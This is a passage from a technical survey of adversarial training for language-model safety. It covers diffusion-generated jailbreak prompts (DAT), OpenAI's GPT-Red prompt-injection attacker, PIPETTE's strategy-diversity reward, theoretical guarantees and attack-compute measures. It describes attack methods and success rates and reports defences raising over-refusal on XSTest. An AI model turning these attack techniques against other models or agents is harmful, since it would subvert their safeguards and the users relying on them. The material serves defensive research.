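Rarity under a language model is different from distance between texts. A German translation of an English request changes nearly every word, but the first few tokens largely determine the language, so the later ones add little to the KL divergence from the reference model. If that model writes one prompt in 1,000 in German, moving entirely into German gives a divergence of 6.9 nats, which a loss advantage of 0.9 can offset at τ = 0.1. Moving to a single text of 20 tokens, each with a probability of 1%, gives a divergence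 of 92 nats.

### Prompts from a diffusion model

A different generator can widen the effective support. In Distributional Adversarial Training (DAT), released in February 2026, Hu, Dornbusch and colleagues use a diffusion language model. An ordinary language model generates an answer from a prompt, but a diffusion language model learns prompts and answers jointly, so it can also start from an answer and generate prompts that might have led to it.

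Write P(x, y) for the natural distribution of prompts x and answers y. The generator's target is

P(x|y) = P(x) P(y|x) / P(y).

This target is an exponential tilt of the natural prompt distribution P(x) at a temperature of 1, with log P(y|x) in place of the prompt loss. It therefore favours prompts that people are likely to write and that usually lead to the given harmful answer. It doesn't depend on the defender, so it misses weaknesses specific to one model.

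The training data come from a benchmark of harmful behaviours, each with a harmful answer. For each behaviour, Hu, Dornbusch and colleagues sample 1,000 candidate prompts, test them on the model they want to protect, and keep the 16 most effective, which gives 1,600 prompts in total. They then perturb the embeddings of these prompts, as in continuous adversarial training, and train the model to refuse. A penalty keeps the model's answers to ordinary prompts close to those of the original model.

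The table gives the results in per cent. MixAT is the method that combines perturbed embeddings with adversarial text. Each attack makes several attempts at 100 behaviours from a different benchmark, and a behaviour counts as broken if any attempt succeeds. "Any attack" also includes repeated sampling with the original request. The last column gives the share of requests the model answered on XSTest, a test of over-refusal.

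| Model and training | Gradient-guided search | Rewriting by a language model | Random text changes | Diffusion prompts | Any attack | XSTest requests answered |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B, original | 39 | 30 | 99 | 98 | 100 | 66.0 |
| Continuous training | 4 | 13 | 0 | 88 | 88 | 46.4 |
| MixAT | 4 | 3 | 2 | 77 | 77 | 45.6 |
| Diffusion prompts only | 20 | 13 | 88 | 23 | 88 | 53.6 |
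| DAT | 8 | 8 | 0 | 32 | 36 | 46.4 |
| Qwen2.5-14B, original | 92 | 45 | 98 | 99 | 100 | 74.8 |
| Continuous training | 9 | 14 | 11 | 92 | 93 | 54.4 |
| MixAT | 5 | 2 | 0 | 75 | 75 | 38.8 |
| DAT | 5 | 0 | 2 | 14 | 18 | 46.4 |

DAT has by far the lowest overall attack success on both models, but almost all of its lead comes from diffusion prompts, which were generated by the same technique as its training prompts. On Llama-3-8B, the other attacks together broke between 8 and 18 behaviours after DAT and between 4 and 10 after MixAT. On Qwen2.5-14B, they broke between 5 and 8 after DAT and between 5 and 7 after MixAT. DAT fixes a major weakness in earlier defences, but it isn't clearly better than MixAT against attacks from other sources.

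Hu, Dornbusch and colleagues motivate the method with translated and past-tense requests but don't evaluate either as a separate attack. The diffusion model may write some prompts of these kinds, but the results don't show how the defender handles them.

Both models refused many more harmless requests after DAT. Llama-3-8B answered 66% of the XSTest requests before training and 46% after DAT, the same as after continuous training alone. Qwen2.5-14B fell from 75% to 46%, which is lower than with continuous training but higher than with MixAT. General knowledge scores hardly changed on Llama-3-8B and fell by 1.6 points on Qwen2.5-14B. With other DAT settings, Llama-3-8B's XSTest compliance stayed close to the original model's, and it still resisted diffusion prompts as well as it did with earlier methods.

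Raising the number of different prompts per behaviour from 1 to 16 also reduced the success rate of diffusion prompts on Llama-3-8B from 54% to 22%, while compliance stayed at around 40%.

### Testing the bound

Hu, Dornbusch and colleagues support DAT with a theorem. Let D(x|y) be the diffusion model's distribution of prompts for a harmful answer y. The robust loss is the highest loss that an allowed perturbation of the embeddings can cause. Suppose that this loss lies between −M and M, and that the total variation distance between P(x|y) and D(x|y) is at most ε on average over harmful answers. Then

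|R_pop(θ) − R_diff(θ)| ≤ 2Mε,

where R_pop is the expected robust loss on the natural population and R_diff is the same quantity with the diffusion model's prompts. This is the same total variation limit as for a mixture of ordinary and attacker prompts, but with a loss range of 2M instead of 1. For a loss between 0 and 1, the bound is just ε.

The main text of the paper defines R_pop over all natural pairs of prompts and answers, but the theorem's proof uses only pairs with harmful answers. The theorem holds for those pairs but not for all natural pairs. Suppose 1% of natural pairs have harmful answers, the loss is 1 on those pairs and 0 on the rest, and the diffusion model is perfect. Then ε is zero and R_diff is 1, but the average loss over all pairs is 0.01. The theorem therefore bounds the loss on prompts that go with harmful answers and doesn't cover over-refusal.

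The proof also averages over the natural distribution of harmful answers, whereas training uses the answers to 100 behaviours from a benchmark. If the benchmark omits a kind of harm, even a perfect diffusion model won't be asked for the prompts that lead to it.

Hu, Dornbusch and colleagues assume that ε is small, but nobody can measure it directly because P is unknown. It could easily be large for text, since small errors accumulate over a prompt. If the diffusion model's distribution differs from the natural one by 5% at each of 20 tokens, the distance over whole prompts can be as high as 1 − 0.95²⁰, or about 0.64.

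The filter causes a more serious problem because it breaks the fidelity assumption for the distribution that the defender trains on. Keeping the top 1.6% of candidates removes 98.4% of the diffusion model's probability and multiplies the rest by 62.5, so the total variation distance between the filtered distribution and D(x|y) is 0.984. Even if D(x|y) matched P(x|y) perfectly, the training distribution would still be 0.984 away from the natural one. For a loss between 0 and 1, the bound then allows a gap of 0.984, which is almost no restriction.

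If a developer ranked the 1,000 candidate prompts by the current defender's loss and kept the worst 16, the average loss on those 16 would be an upper bound on the average loss over all 1,000. The average over the worst 1.6% of prompts is the CVaR at that level, and it is never lower than the average over all candidates. But DAT ranks the candidates only once, on the model before training, and by an estimate of how harmful the answer is. After training, the worst prompts may be among the 984 that the filter removed, so the bound may not hold.

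The filter nevertheless seems to help. At equal compliance, training on the 16 most effective prompts per behaviour gave 78% robustness to diffusion prompts, while training on the 16 least effective gave 39%. Training on just one of the most effective prompts per behaviour gave 46%. This result fits DRO, which favours high-loss prompts, better than it fits the theorem, which would favour an unfiltered sample. A direct test would also need a model trained on 16 unfiltered prompts per behaviour.

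### GPT-Red

OpenAI widened the effective support mainly through scale and variety. Most of GPT-Red's training concerns prompt injection, in which an outsider plants instructions in a web page, email or file to get a model to follow them. Because the user's request is usually harmless, the defender should ignore the planted instructions and finish the task rather than refuse to act.

GPT-Red earns a reward for causing a valid failure, and the defenders earn one for resisting the attack and completing the task. Before submitting an attack, GPT-Red can test it on the defender and revise it based on the response. Repeated attempts widen the range of attacks it can find. A style of attack that it would try only 1% of the time has a 63% chance of appearing at least once in 100 independent attempts, and feedback can raise that chance.

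In early runs with one defender, the attacker often settled on a narrow class of attacks. OpenAI therefore trained GPT-Red against many defenders with different strengths. Each defender has its own worst-case distribution, so an attacker that adapts to the defender it faces has to learn several. In one experiment with nine frozen defenders, attacks that worked on one often failed on others, which suggests that the attacker had learned to exploit weaknesses particular to each defender.

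Validity checks limit the support explicitly. GPT-Red may change only one tool response or a small set of unprivileged files, and it gets no reward if a program or a language model finds that an attack breaks the rules. These limits keep the defenders from training on situations that a real outsider couldn't create, but they also exclude attacks by an outsider who controls two tool responses at once from the ambiguity set.

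When OpenAI trained GPT-5.6, it sorted a set of GPT-Red's attacks by average success rate against a defender, trained on the weaker half, and kept the stronger half for testing. It also held out one dataset from each domain, such as web search, and the whole domain of agentic coding, in which a model writes and runs software with tools. OpenAI measured its own model in all these tests.

| Test of GPT-5.6 | Source of the attacks | Result |
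|---|---|---|
| Stronger attacks, held-out datasets and a held-out domain | GPT-Red | Defence success above 50%, up to 89% |
| Held-out exercise modelled on a 2025 public competition | GPT-Red, with repeated access to the defender | Attack success below 4% |
| Human attacks from that competition | People | No successes, after correction of one grading error |
| Direct prompt injections, in which the attacker writes the message itself | GPT-Red | Failure on 0.05% |

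The last figure comes from OpenAI's announcement of July 2026 and the others from its paper. The results aren't comparable, because the first test deliberately includes attacks that had succeeded most often. Grading errors also make a perfect score impossible on some tests. In the hardest category, defences succeed just over 50% of the time, so nearly half of the attacks still succeed.

GPT-Red trained against models up to GPT-5.5, and OpenAI then trained GPT-5.6 on its attacks. In the held-out exercise, GPT-Red could adapt its attacks to GPT-5.6, but it had been trained only against older models. An attacker trained against GPT-5.6 itself would be a harder test. The human attacks are also a weak test of GPT-5.6, because people wrote them in 2025, before it existed.

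OpenAI says it ran targeted tests of over-refusal and found normal capabilities unaffected. Neither the announcement nor the paper's text gives figures for over-refusal, so readers can't compare any increase with DAT's 20-point fall on XSTest.

### The variety of training attacks

GPT-Red's results don't show how much of the improvement comes from varied attacks and how much from the amount of training. *PIPETTE* (He, Wang and colleagues, 2026) examines variety more directly, using much smaller models. The team trained two existing attackers, RL-Hammer and PISmith, to plant prompt injections in 560 tasks. They collected every successful attack, trained defenders on each collection, and tested the defenders against three new attack methods on 40 tasks from another benchmark.

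They then repeated the procedure with their own attacker, PIPETTE-Red. The table gives the share of training tasks on which each attacker succeeded at least once, followed by the highest success rate among the three new attacks. The defenders trained either by reinforcement learning or by imitating correct actions.

| Model and attacker | Training tasks broken | Attacks collected | New attacks, after reinforcement learning | New attacks, after imitation |
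|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B, RL-Hammer | 33.4% | 4,282 | 27.5% | 15.0% |
| Qwen3-4B, PISmith | 68.8% | 7,132 | 47.5% | 12.5% |
| Qwen3-4B, PIPETTE-Red | 70.5% | 8,299 | 20.0% | 2.5% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, RL-Hammer | 25.2% | 1,671 | 25.0% | 15.0% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, PISmith | 27.3% | 1,783 | 27.5% | 20.0% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, PIPETTE-Red | 41.1% | 2,112 | 10.0% | 5.0% |

PISmith broke more training tasks than RL-Hammer on both models, but its attacks produced the weaker defender in three of four comparisons. Only one of these three differences is large. In the other two, the weaker defender failed on one or two more of the 40 test tasks, each worth 2.5 points. A more successful attacker therefore needn't produce a better defender, but these results don't show that it usually produces a worse one.

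He and colleagues suspect that the two older attackers kept reusing a few strategies. Both have terms that encourage variety, but these measure differences in wording, which an attacker can increase without changing its strategy. PIPETTE-Red has a reward for new strategies instead:

1. A language model describes how each successful attack redirects the defender.
2. An algorithm turns the descriptions into vectors and finds 32 basic strategies that can be combined to approximate them.
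3. For each new attack, another language model grades how well the known strategies explain it, on a scale that runs from 0 to 1.
4. A successful attack earns a bonus of 1 minus this grade. The algorithm rebuilds its list of strategies every 25 training steps, so repeating a recent discovery soon earns little.

The same grade roughly measures effective support. He and colleagues checked how well each attacker's list of strategies explained a separate family of attacks. For RL-Hammer, the average grade levelled off at about 0.20 on Qwen3-4B and 0.35 on Llama-3.1-8B. PISmith's average grade stopped rising or fell slightly after the first two lists. PIPETTE-Red's reached about 0.60 and 0.77 on the same two models.

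The grade reflects the grading method as well as coverage. A growing collection of attacks can't lose a strategy it already contains, so a falling grade must come partly from the method. He and his colleagues suggest that frequent strategies crowd out rare ones in the list. They haven't checked the grades against human judgement, and they don't claim that narrow coverage alone explains the weaker defenders.

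PISmith and PIPETTE-Red on Qwen3-4B are the most useful pair to compare because they broke almost the same share of training tasks. PIPETTE-Red collected only 16% more attacks, but training on its attacks instead of PISmith's cut the success rate of new attacks from 47.5% to 20.0% with reinforcement learning and from 12.5% to 2.5% with imitation. The larger collection could explain part of this gain, but the variety of the attacks seems the likelier cause of most of it.

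The complete PIPETTE method also teaches the defender to check each observation for planted instructions and rewards individual tokens that serve the user's task. After training, the success rate of an evolutionary search with up to 248 attempts per task fell from 70% to 5% against a 27-billion-parameter Qwen model and from 92.5% to 10% against GPT-OSS-20B. Without an attack, both models' task completion rates fell by about one percentage point.

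These rates come from a stress test and don't estimate the rates for all tasks, because He and colleagues chose tasks where simpler attacks had already worked on an untrained Qwen3-4B. The attacker in the search was also a small model, with 4 billion parameters, and a stronger one might find more.

### Testing beyond the generator's reach

Held-out attacks also come from a generator or a group of people with its own effective support. The Llama-3-8B results show that little resistance may carry over from one source to another. Continuous training cut the success rate of random text changes from 99% to 0%, but diffusion prompts still succeeded 88% of the time. Training on diffusion prompts alone cut their success rate from 98% to 23%, while random text changes still worked 88% of the time. Each model would have looked fairly secure if tested only on the kind of attack it had learned to resist.

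A held-out test is therefore more informative when its attacks have less in common with the training attacks. The stronger half of GPT-Red's attacks shows that GPT-5.6 can resist harder attacks than it trained on. But GPT-Red wrote both halves, so neither half includes the kinds of attack it never writes. Agentic coding is a better test of generalization because the tasks are new to the defender, although GPT-Red still wrote the attacks. PIPETTE's tests give better evidence about unfamiliar attacks, at least for small models and a few hundred attempts, because they change both the tasks and the method of attack and let the attacker adapt to the finished defender.

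A stronger attacker doesn't necessarily cover everything that a weaker one finds. On the competition's scenarios, GPT-Red succeeded against GPT-5.1 in 84% of cases, while people succeeded in 13%. OpenAI notes that people may still find scenarios or classes of attack that GPT-Red misses. It also says that GPT-Red has had less training on images, multi-turn conversations, and attempts to get prohibited content. Good results on single planted texts are weak evidence of performance in those areas.

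A developer can check whether a KL-penalized attacker was likely to produce a particular kind of attack, but only after someone has found that kind. The developer samples prompts from the reference model and counts how many are of that kind. If a million samples contain none, p_ref(A), the kind's probability under the reference model, is probably below three in a million. With τ = 0.1 and a loss advantage of at most 0.9, even a perfect attacker would then give that kind no more than about 2.4% of its weight. Adding examples to the reference model's training data would raise p_ref(A). If it reached one in 1,000, the attacker could give that kind most of its weight.

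## What low loss against the attacker guarantees

After training, a developer can sample prompts from the attacker's distribution q_A and measure the defender's average loss on them. For any ambiguity set Q that contains q_A,

E_{q_A}[ℓ(x, θ)] ≤ max over q in Q of E_q[ℓ(x, θ)],

because the maximum over a set is at least as large as the value at any one member. The measured loss is therefore a lower bound on the worst case. A high value proves that the defender is unsafe, but a low one may mean only that the attacker is weak.

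### The attacker's shortfall

The worst-case loss is the measured loss plus the attacker's shortfall, the extra loss that the worst distribution in Q would cause. The shortfall is never negative, and the developer can't compute it without knowing the worst case.

In the four-type example, suppose the attacker writes only the known attack style, and training cuts the defender's loss on that style from 0.60 to 0.02. Let Q contain every distribution over the four types.

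| | Measured loss | Shortfall | Worst-case loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 0.60 | 0.30 | 0.90 |
| After training, rephrasing still at 0.90 | 0.02 | 0.88 | 0.90 |
| After training, rephrasing down to 0.03 | 0.02 | 0.08 | 0.10 |

The developer sees the same improvement in the last two rows. In the second-to-last row, training has made the attacker ineffective without making the defender safer in the worst case.

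Shortfalls can be this large in practice. Against GPT-4.1, Bullwinkel and colleagues found that their best trained attacker succeeded 90% to 91% of the time, while models that had merely lost their safety training did poorly as attackers. Ehghaghi, Ecsedi and colleagues (2026), in *Risk Under Pressure*, cite a similar finding by Nasr and colleagues, who adapted their attacks to 12 recent defences and broke them more than 90% of the time. The defences' original evaluations had reported failure rates near zero.

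### Bounds from above

The dual form for KL balls gives an upper bound on the worst-case loss. For a ball centred on the reference model, the worst-case loss is at most τ log E_{p_ref}[exp(ℓ(x, θ)/τ)] + τρ at any temperature τ. The developer can estimate this bound by sampling from the reference model, without training an attacker. In the earlier example, where the reference model writes the known attack style 7% of the time and the rephrasing 3%, the bound at τ = 0.1 and ρ = 3.04 is 0.864. An attacker that writes only the known style is inside this ball and has a measured loss of 0.60. The worst case is therefore between 0.60 and 0.864, and the attacker's shortfall is at most 0.264.

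Small samples tend to make this estimate too low, as small batches do in training. With 50 prompts, there is a 22% chance of drawing no rephrasings. If the other types appear in their usual proportions, the estimated bound is then about 0.65, below the true worst case. The Wasserstein bound can also be estimated too low, because it requires the true maximum of each inner search, which the search may miss. Neither bound covers distributions outside its ball.

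### The equilibrium argument

*Chasing Moving Targets with Online Self-Play Reinforcement Learning for Safer Language Models* (Liu, Jiang et al., 2025) offers a different kind of guarantee. In its theoretical game, a judge gives each answer a reward between −1 and 1, with −1 for unsafe answers and at least 0 for safe ones. The defender maximizes the expected reward and the attacker minimizes it. A Nash equilibrium is a pair of strategies from which neither player can gain by changing only its own strategy.

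Their theorem is that, at a Nash equilibrium, the defender answers every prompt safely. The proof is by contradiction:

1. Suppose the defender gives an unsafe answer to some prompt x₀. An attacker that always writes x₀ would then hold the reward at −1.
2. The equilibrium attacker must do at least as well, so the reward at equilibrium is also −1.
3. A defender that refuses everything would get at least 0. The equilibrium defender could therefore gain by switching, which contradicts the definition of an equilibrium.

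The argument holds only if the two players' rewards are exactly opposed, a refusal never scores below zero, the attacker can write any prompt without penalty, and the players are at an exact equilibrium.

It also treats the defender's answer to each prompt as fixed. For a defender that samples its answers, the same steps show only that the expected reward on each prompt is at least zero. A defender could give an excellent answer, worth 1, half the time and an unsafe one the other half, and still meet this condition on a prompt that the attacker never writes.

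Wen, He and colleagues (2026) point out in *MAGIC* that the guarantee holds only in expectation, and they use a stricter equilibrium in which the defender must respond optimally to every possible prompt, including those the attacker never writes. If a safe refusal is always available, all of this defender's answers are safe. But the proof doesn't involve the attacker. It assumes the optimal defender that adversarial training is supposed to produce. Wen and colleagues acknowledge that computing the exact equilibrium is generally intractable for language models, and they approximate it by training the attacker and defender in turn.

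Liu and colleagues tested their approach on five models with 3 to 14 billion parameters. The same model rewrites seed prompts as the attacker and answers them as the defender. The seeds come from 26,000 prompts, half of them harmless. The table gives attack success rates in per cent for the three Qwen2.5 models, before and after training. The adversarial prompts come from the WildJailbreak dataset, which also supplied the seeds.

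| Model | Adversarial prompts, before | After | Iterative rewriting, before | After | Multi-turn attack, before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3B | 86.6 | 53.9 | 29.7 | 14.8 | 88 | 62 |
| 7B | 86.4 | 48.9 | 30.5 | 18.5 | 88 | 80 |
| 14B | 74.2 | 37.2 | 21.8 | 10.8 | 76 | 66 |

These are real improvements, and the models complied slightly more often with the harmless requests in XSTest. Training against a live attacker also helped, since a 14B defender trained on a fixed set of attacks still failed on 50.5% of the adversarial prompts.

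During training, the defender's rate of harmless answers settled near 100%, so its measured loss against its own attacker was close to zero. Prompts from WildJailbreak still succeeded 21% to 54% of the time across the five models. For any ambiguity set that contains both prompt distributions, the attacker therefore fell short of the worst-case loss by about that much or more.

### Relaxing the theorem's premises

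**A KL penalty on the attacker.** With the penalty, an attacker that always writes x₀ pays τ log(1/p_ref(x₀)). If the attacker is optimal and F(θ) is its penalized loss, the first two steps of the proof give only

ℓ(x₀, θ) ≤ F(θ) + τ log(1/p_ref(x₀)).

With τ = 0.1 and F(θ) = 0.01, the loss on a prompt that the reference model generates once in 1,000 samples could be as high as 0.70. For prompts rarer than about one in 20,000, the bound exceeds 1 and is useless. Liu and colleagues use a much weaker penalty coefficient of 0.01, but they stop training after 200 steps, which probably restricts their attacker more than the penalty does.

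Paulus and colleagues penalize the defender as well. Its best distribution of answers is then an exponential tilt of the original model's, using the reward instead of the loss, so harmful answers never disappear. If the original model answers harmfully 90% of the time and a safe answer has a reward 1 higher than a harmful one, the defender still answers harmfully 0.04% of the time at τ = 0.1. They show that the equilibrium is unique when the answers to each prompt can vary independently. In that case, the defender's best distribution of answers to a prompt doesn't depend on the attacker. The attacker matters in practice because a network shares its parameters across prompts and trains on only some of them.

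The theorem requires the attacker's and defender's rewards to be exactly opposed. *AgentSafeEvo* (2026), a method for models that use tools, meets this requirement by setting the attacker's reward for each task to the negative of the defender's mean reward. Paulus and colleagues deliberately use rewards that aren't exactly opposed, so their equilibrium attacker need not choose the prompts that hurt the defender most.

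Liu and colleagues add rewards for correct formatting and for keeping the seed's intent, treat these as constraints on the players, and argue that the theorem still applies. But one constraint is that the defender must not refuse harmless requests, which rules out the always-refusing defender used in the third step of the proof. The proof still works if some permitted defender can refuse every harmful prompt and answer every harmless one, but no defender can do this when a researcher and a criminal send the same text.

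The theorem concerns answers that the judge considers safe. If the judge misses the harmful answers to x₀, an equilibrium defender may give them, and the attacker gains nothing by writing x₀. If the judge sometimes marks a proper refusal as unsafe, the third step fails too. Liu and colleagues found that their models also improved when other judges scored the answers. This is good evidence that the improvement isn't just a product of the training judge's mistakes, but it doesn't extend the theorem to harms that the training judge misses.

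Suppose training stops early, when the attacker could still improve its result by at most ε_A by switching strategy, and the defender by at most ε_D. The same proof then shows that the expected reward on every prompt is at least −(ε_A + ε_D), so the guarantee weakens gradually as training falls further short of equilibrium. But to use this bound, the developer needs to know ε_A, which is the attacker's shortfall expressed as a reward. That shortfall is unknown, which is also why the measured loss is hard to interpret.

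### Cycling and replay

Training may also fail to approach an equilibrium. Suppose a defender learns to resist attack style A, and the attacker switches to style B. The defender then learns to resist B but forgets A, and the attacker switches back. If the loss is 0.02 on the latest style and 0.90 on the other, the loss measured after each round of defence training is 0.02, while the worst-case loss stays at 0.90.

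This can happen even in very simple games. Let the defender choose a number u to lower the product uv, while the attacker chooses v to raise it. The equilibrium is at u = v = 0. If both take gradient steps of size η at the same time, u becomes u − ηv and v becomes v + ηu. The squared distance from the equilibrium is then

(u − ηv)² + (v + ηu)² = (1 + η²)(u² + v²),

so every step takes the players further away as they circle around it.

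Replay mixes prompts from earlier attackers into the defender's training data, so the defender trains against styles A and B together. If its network can handle both, the cycle ends. Otherwise, training has to settle on a compromise between them. Low loss on each saved attacker bounds the loss on every mixture of them, but this bound doesn't cover attacks that no saved attacker writes. P-DRO bounds its classifiers' loss in the same way, by selecting them against saved adversaries.

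In *Be Your Own Red Teamer*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026) keep a replay pool of prompts on which the defender got a low reward. They replay a prompt more often if its reward is low or if they have seldom replayed it, and remove it once the defender handles it well. This focuses training on persistent failures, but it protects less against cycling than keeping every prompt would, because if the defender later forgets how to handle a removed prompt, the attacker has to find it again. *Model-Agnostic Lifelong LLM Safety via Externalized Attack-Defense Co-Evolution* (2026) instead describes a bank of adversarial prompts that keeps growing as the attacker writes new ones.

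Training against a population of opponents, such as GPT-Red's many defenders, makes it harder for either player to succeed with a strategy that works against only one opponent. In a smaller experiment, OpenAI tested attackers from different stages of training against earlier and later defenders. Later attackers did better against nearly all the defenders, and the defender's robustness on held-out tests rose fairly steadily. Neither result suggests much cycling in that run.

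### No-regret learning

No-regret learning gives a guarantee even when the players cycle. Write L(θ, q) for E_q[ℓ(x, θ)], and let θ_t and q_t be the defender and attacker in round t. The defender's regret after T rounds is

Σ L(θ_t, q_t) − min over θ of Σ L(θ, q_t),

which is its total loss minus that of the best single defender in hindsight. The attacker's regret R_A is the total loss that the best single attacker in hindsight would have caused, minus the loss that the actual attackers caused. A learning method has no regret if its regret divided by T goes to zero.

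If the loss is convex in θ, the average parameters θ̄ satisfy

max over q of L(θ̄, q) ≤ max over q of (1/T) Σ L(θ_t, q) = (1/T) Σ L(θ_t, q_t) + R_A/T.

The worst-case loss of the averaged defender is at most the average measured loss plus the attacker's average regret. If the defender also has no regret, this bound approaches the lowest worst-case loss that any defender can achieve.

Theory can sometimes bound the attacker's regret. Suppose the attacker keeps a separate weight for each of N prompts, proportional to exp(η × the prompt's total loss so far). This is an exponential tilt of the uniform distribution. For losses between 0 and 1 and a suitable η, a standard result limits the regret over T rounds to √(T log N / 2). With 20-token prompts and a vocabulary of 100,000, about 11,500 rounds would bring the average regret down to 0.1, but each round would require computing the loss on all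 10¹⁰⁰ prompts. A neural attacker avoids this by sharing parameters across prompts, but then the guarantee no longer applies.

The defender's no-regret guarantee fails as well. Gradient descent has this guarantee when losses are convex, their gradients are bounded and the parameters stay in a bounded region. A neural network's loss isn't convex in its parameters, so descent may settle on a poor defender even when a much better one exists.

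Averaging the parameters can also break a network. For example, a network with two units can compute ReLU(x) − ReLU(−x), which equals x. Swapping the two units doesn't change the output, but averaging the original parameters with the swapped ones sets every weight to zero, so the averaged network outputs 0 for every input.

A developer could avoid averaging by saving every defender and choosing one at random for each prompt. The expected loss is then the average of the saved defenders' losses, whether or not the loss is convex. However, this protects poorly against repeated attempts. With the two defenders from the cycling example, an attack in either style would succeed 46% of the time, and at least one of five independent attempts would succeed 95% of the time.

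### Attacker compute as a measure of pressure

A developer can at least report how hard the attacker tried. Ehghaghi and colleagues measure this in FLOPs, the number of arithmetic operations used. They define computational pressure as the total FLOPs an attack uses over its steps, averaged over prompts. The total includes generating the target's answers, calculating any gradients, and running the attacker model and the judge. They plot the share of successful attacks against computational pressure and record the compute at which the share reaches 50%.

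The experiments covered ten models and three attacks: a gradient-guided search, rewriting by a language model, and fixed templates. Each test allowed up to ten attack steps and was repeated with ten random seeds. The table gives results for 200 harmful behaviours from one of the two benchmarks. Compute is in trillions of FLOPs, and "never" means that the attack didn't reach 50% within ten steps. The three Tulu 3 models come from successive stages of the same training process.

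| Model | Compute to 50%: gradient search | Rewriting | Templates | Success after ten steps: gradient search | Rewriting | Templates |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tulu 3, supervised fine-tuning | never | never | 52.4 | 31% | 42% | 50% |
| Tulu 3, then preference training | 521.2 | 79.9 | 40.9 | 52% | 75% | 67% |
| Tulu 3, then reinforcement learning | 503.6 | 72.4 | 25.7 | 54% | 79% | 90% |
| Qwen2.5, 0.5B | 20.0 | 15.5 | 8.2 | 99% | 99% | 99% |
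| Qwen2.5, 7B | 399.7 | 38.9 | 22.8 | 73% | 97% | 94% |
| Qwen3-4B | never | 31.3 | 21.2 | 36% | 98% | 86% |
| Qwen3-4B with safety training | 189.0 | 44.8 | 24.5 | 67% | 75% | 83% |

Later training stages made Tulu 3 easier to attack. Safety training made Qwen3-4B more resistant to rewriting but less resistant to gradient search. The compute that templates needed to reach 50% against the safety-trained model also varied about fivefold between categories of harm.

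Results on Qwen3-4B show why compute can't replace a varied set of attacks. Gradient search uses the most compute, but it succeeded only 36% of the time, compared with 98% for rewriting. A developer who relied on gradient search alone would have underestimated the worst case by at least 62 points. Extra compute is therefore most informative when the attack method stays the same.

Measuring robustness by the attacker's compute can also make large models look more robust than they are. Going from 0.5 to 7 billion parameters raised the compute needed for gradient search twentyfold, but the compute for each step grows roughly in proportion to the target's size. A 7B model that was just as easy to break would therefore have needed about 14 times as much.

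Ehghaghi and colleagues didn't adapt their attacks to particular defences, and their figures don't include the compute needed to train an attacker, which can be substantial. OpenAI, for example, trained GPT-Red with roughly as much compute as it uses for reinforcement learning on its recent GPT-5 models.

### How many prompts to sample

Even a perfect attacker's distribution requires enough samples. If a type of prompt has probability r, the chance that n independent draws all miss it is (1 − r)ⁿ, or about e^(−rn) when r is small. Setting this to 5% gives

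n = log(20)/r ≈ 3/r.

A developer therefore needs about 3,000 draws to have a 95% chance of seeing a one-in-1,000 type at least once. If the defender fails on that type only some of the time, seeing a failure takes more draws, about 5,000 for a prompt loss of 0.60. About 7,600 draws are enough for a 95% chance of seeing all of 100 such types.

If 3,000 independent prompts produce no failures, the developer can be 95% confident that the failure rate is below 0.1% on the distribution they were drawn from. If an attacker generated the prompts, this bound doesn't apply to the failure rate on users' prompts. Even if the prompts came from users, a service that receives a million prompts a day could still have up to 1,000 failures a day.

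Successive steps of one search, or small variations on the same attack, aren't independent, so they count as fewer draws. Rare types of prompt also quickly become impractical to test for. The earlier one-in-a-billion set makes up about eight in a million of the best attacker's prompts at τ = 0.1, so the developer would need about 375,000 independent draws for a 95% chance of seeing even one prompt from it.
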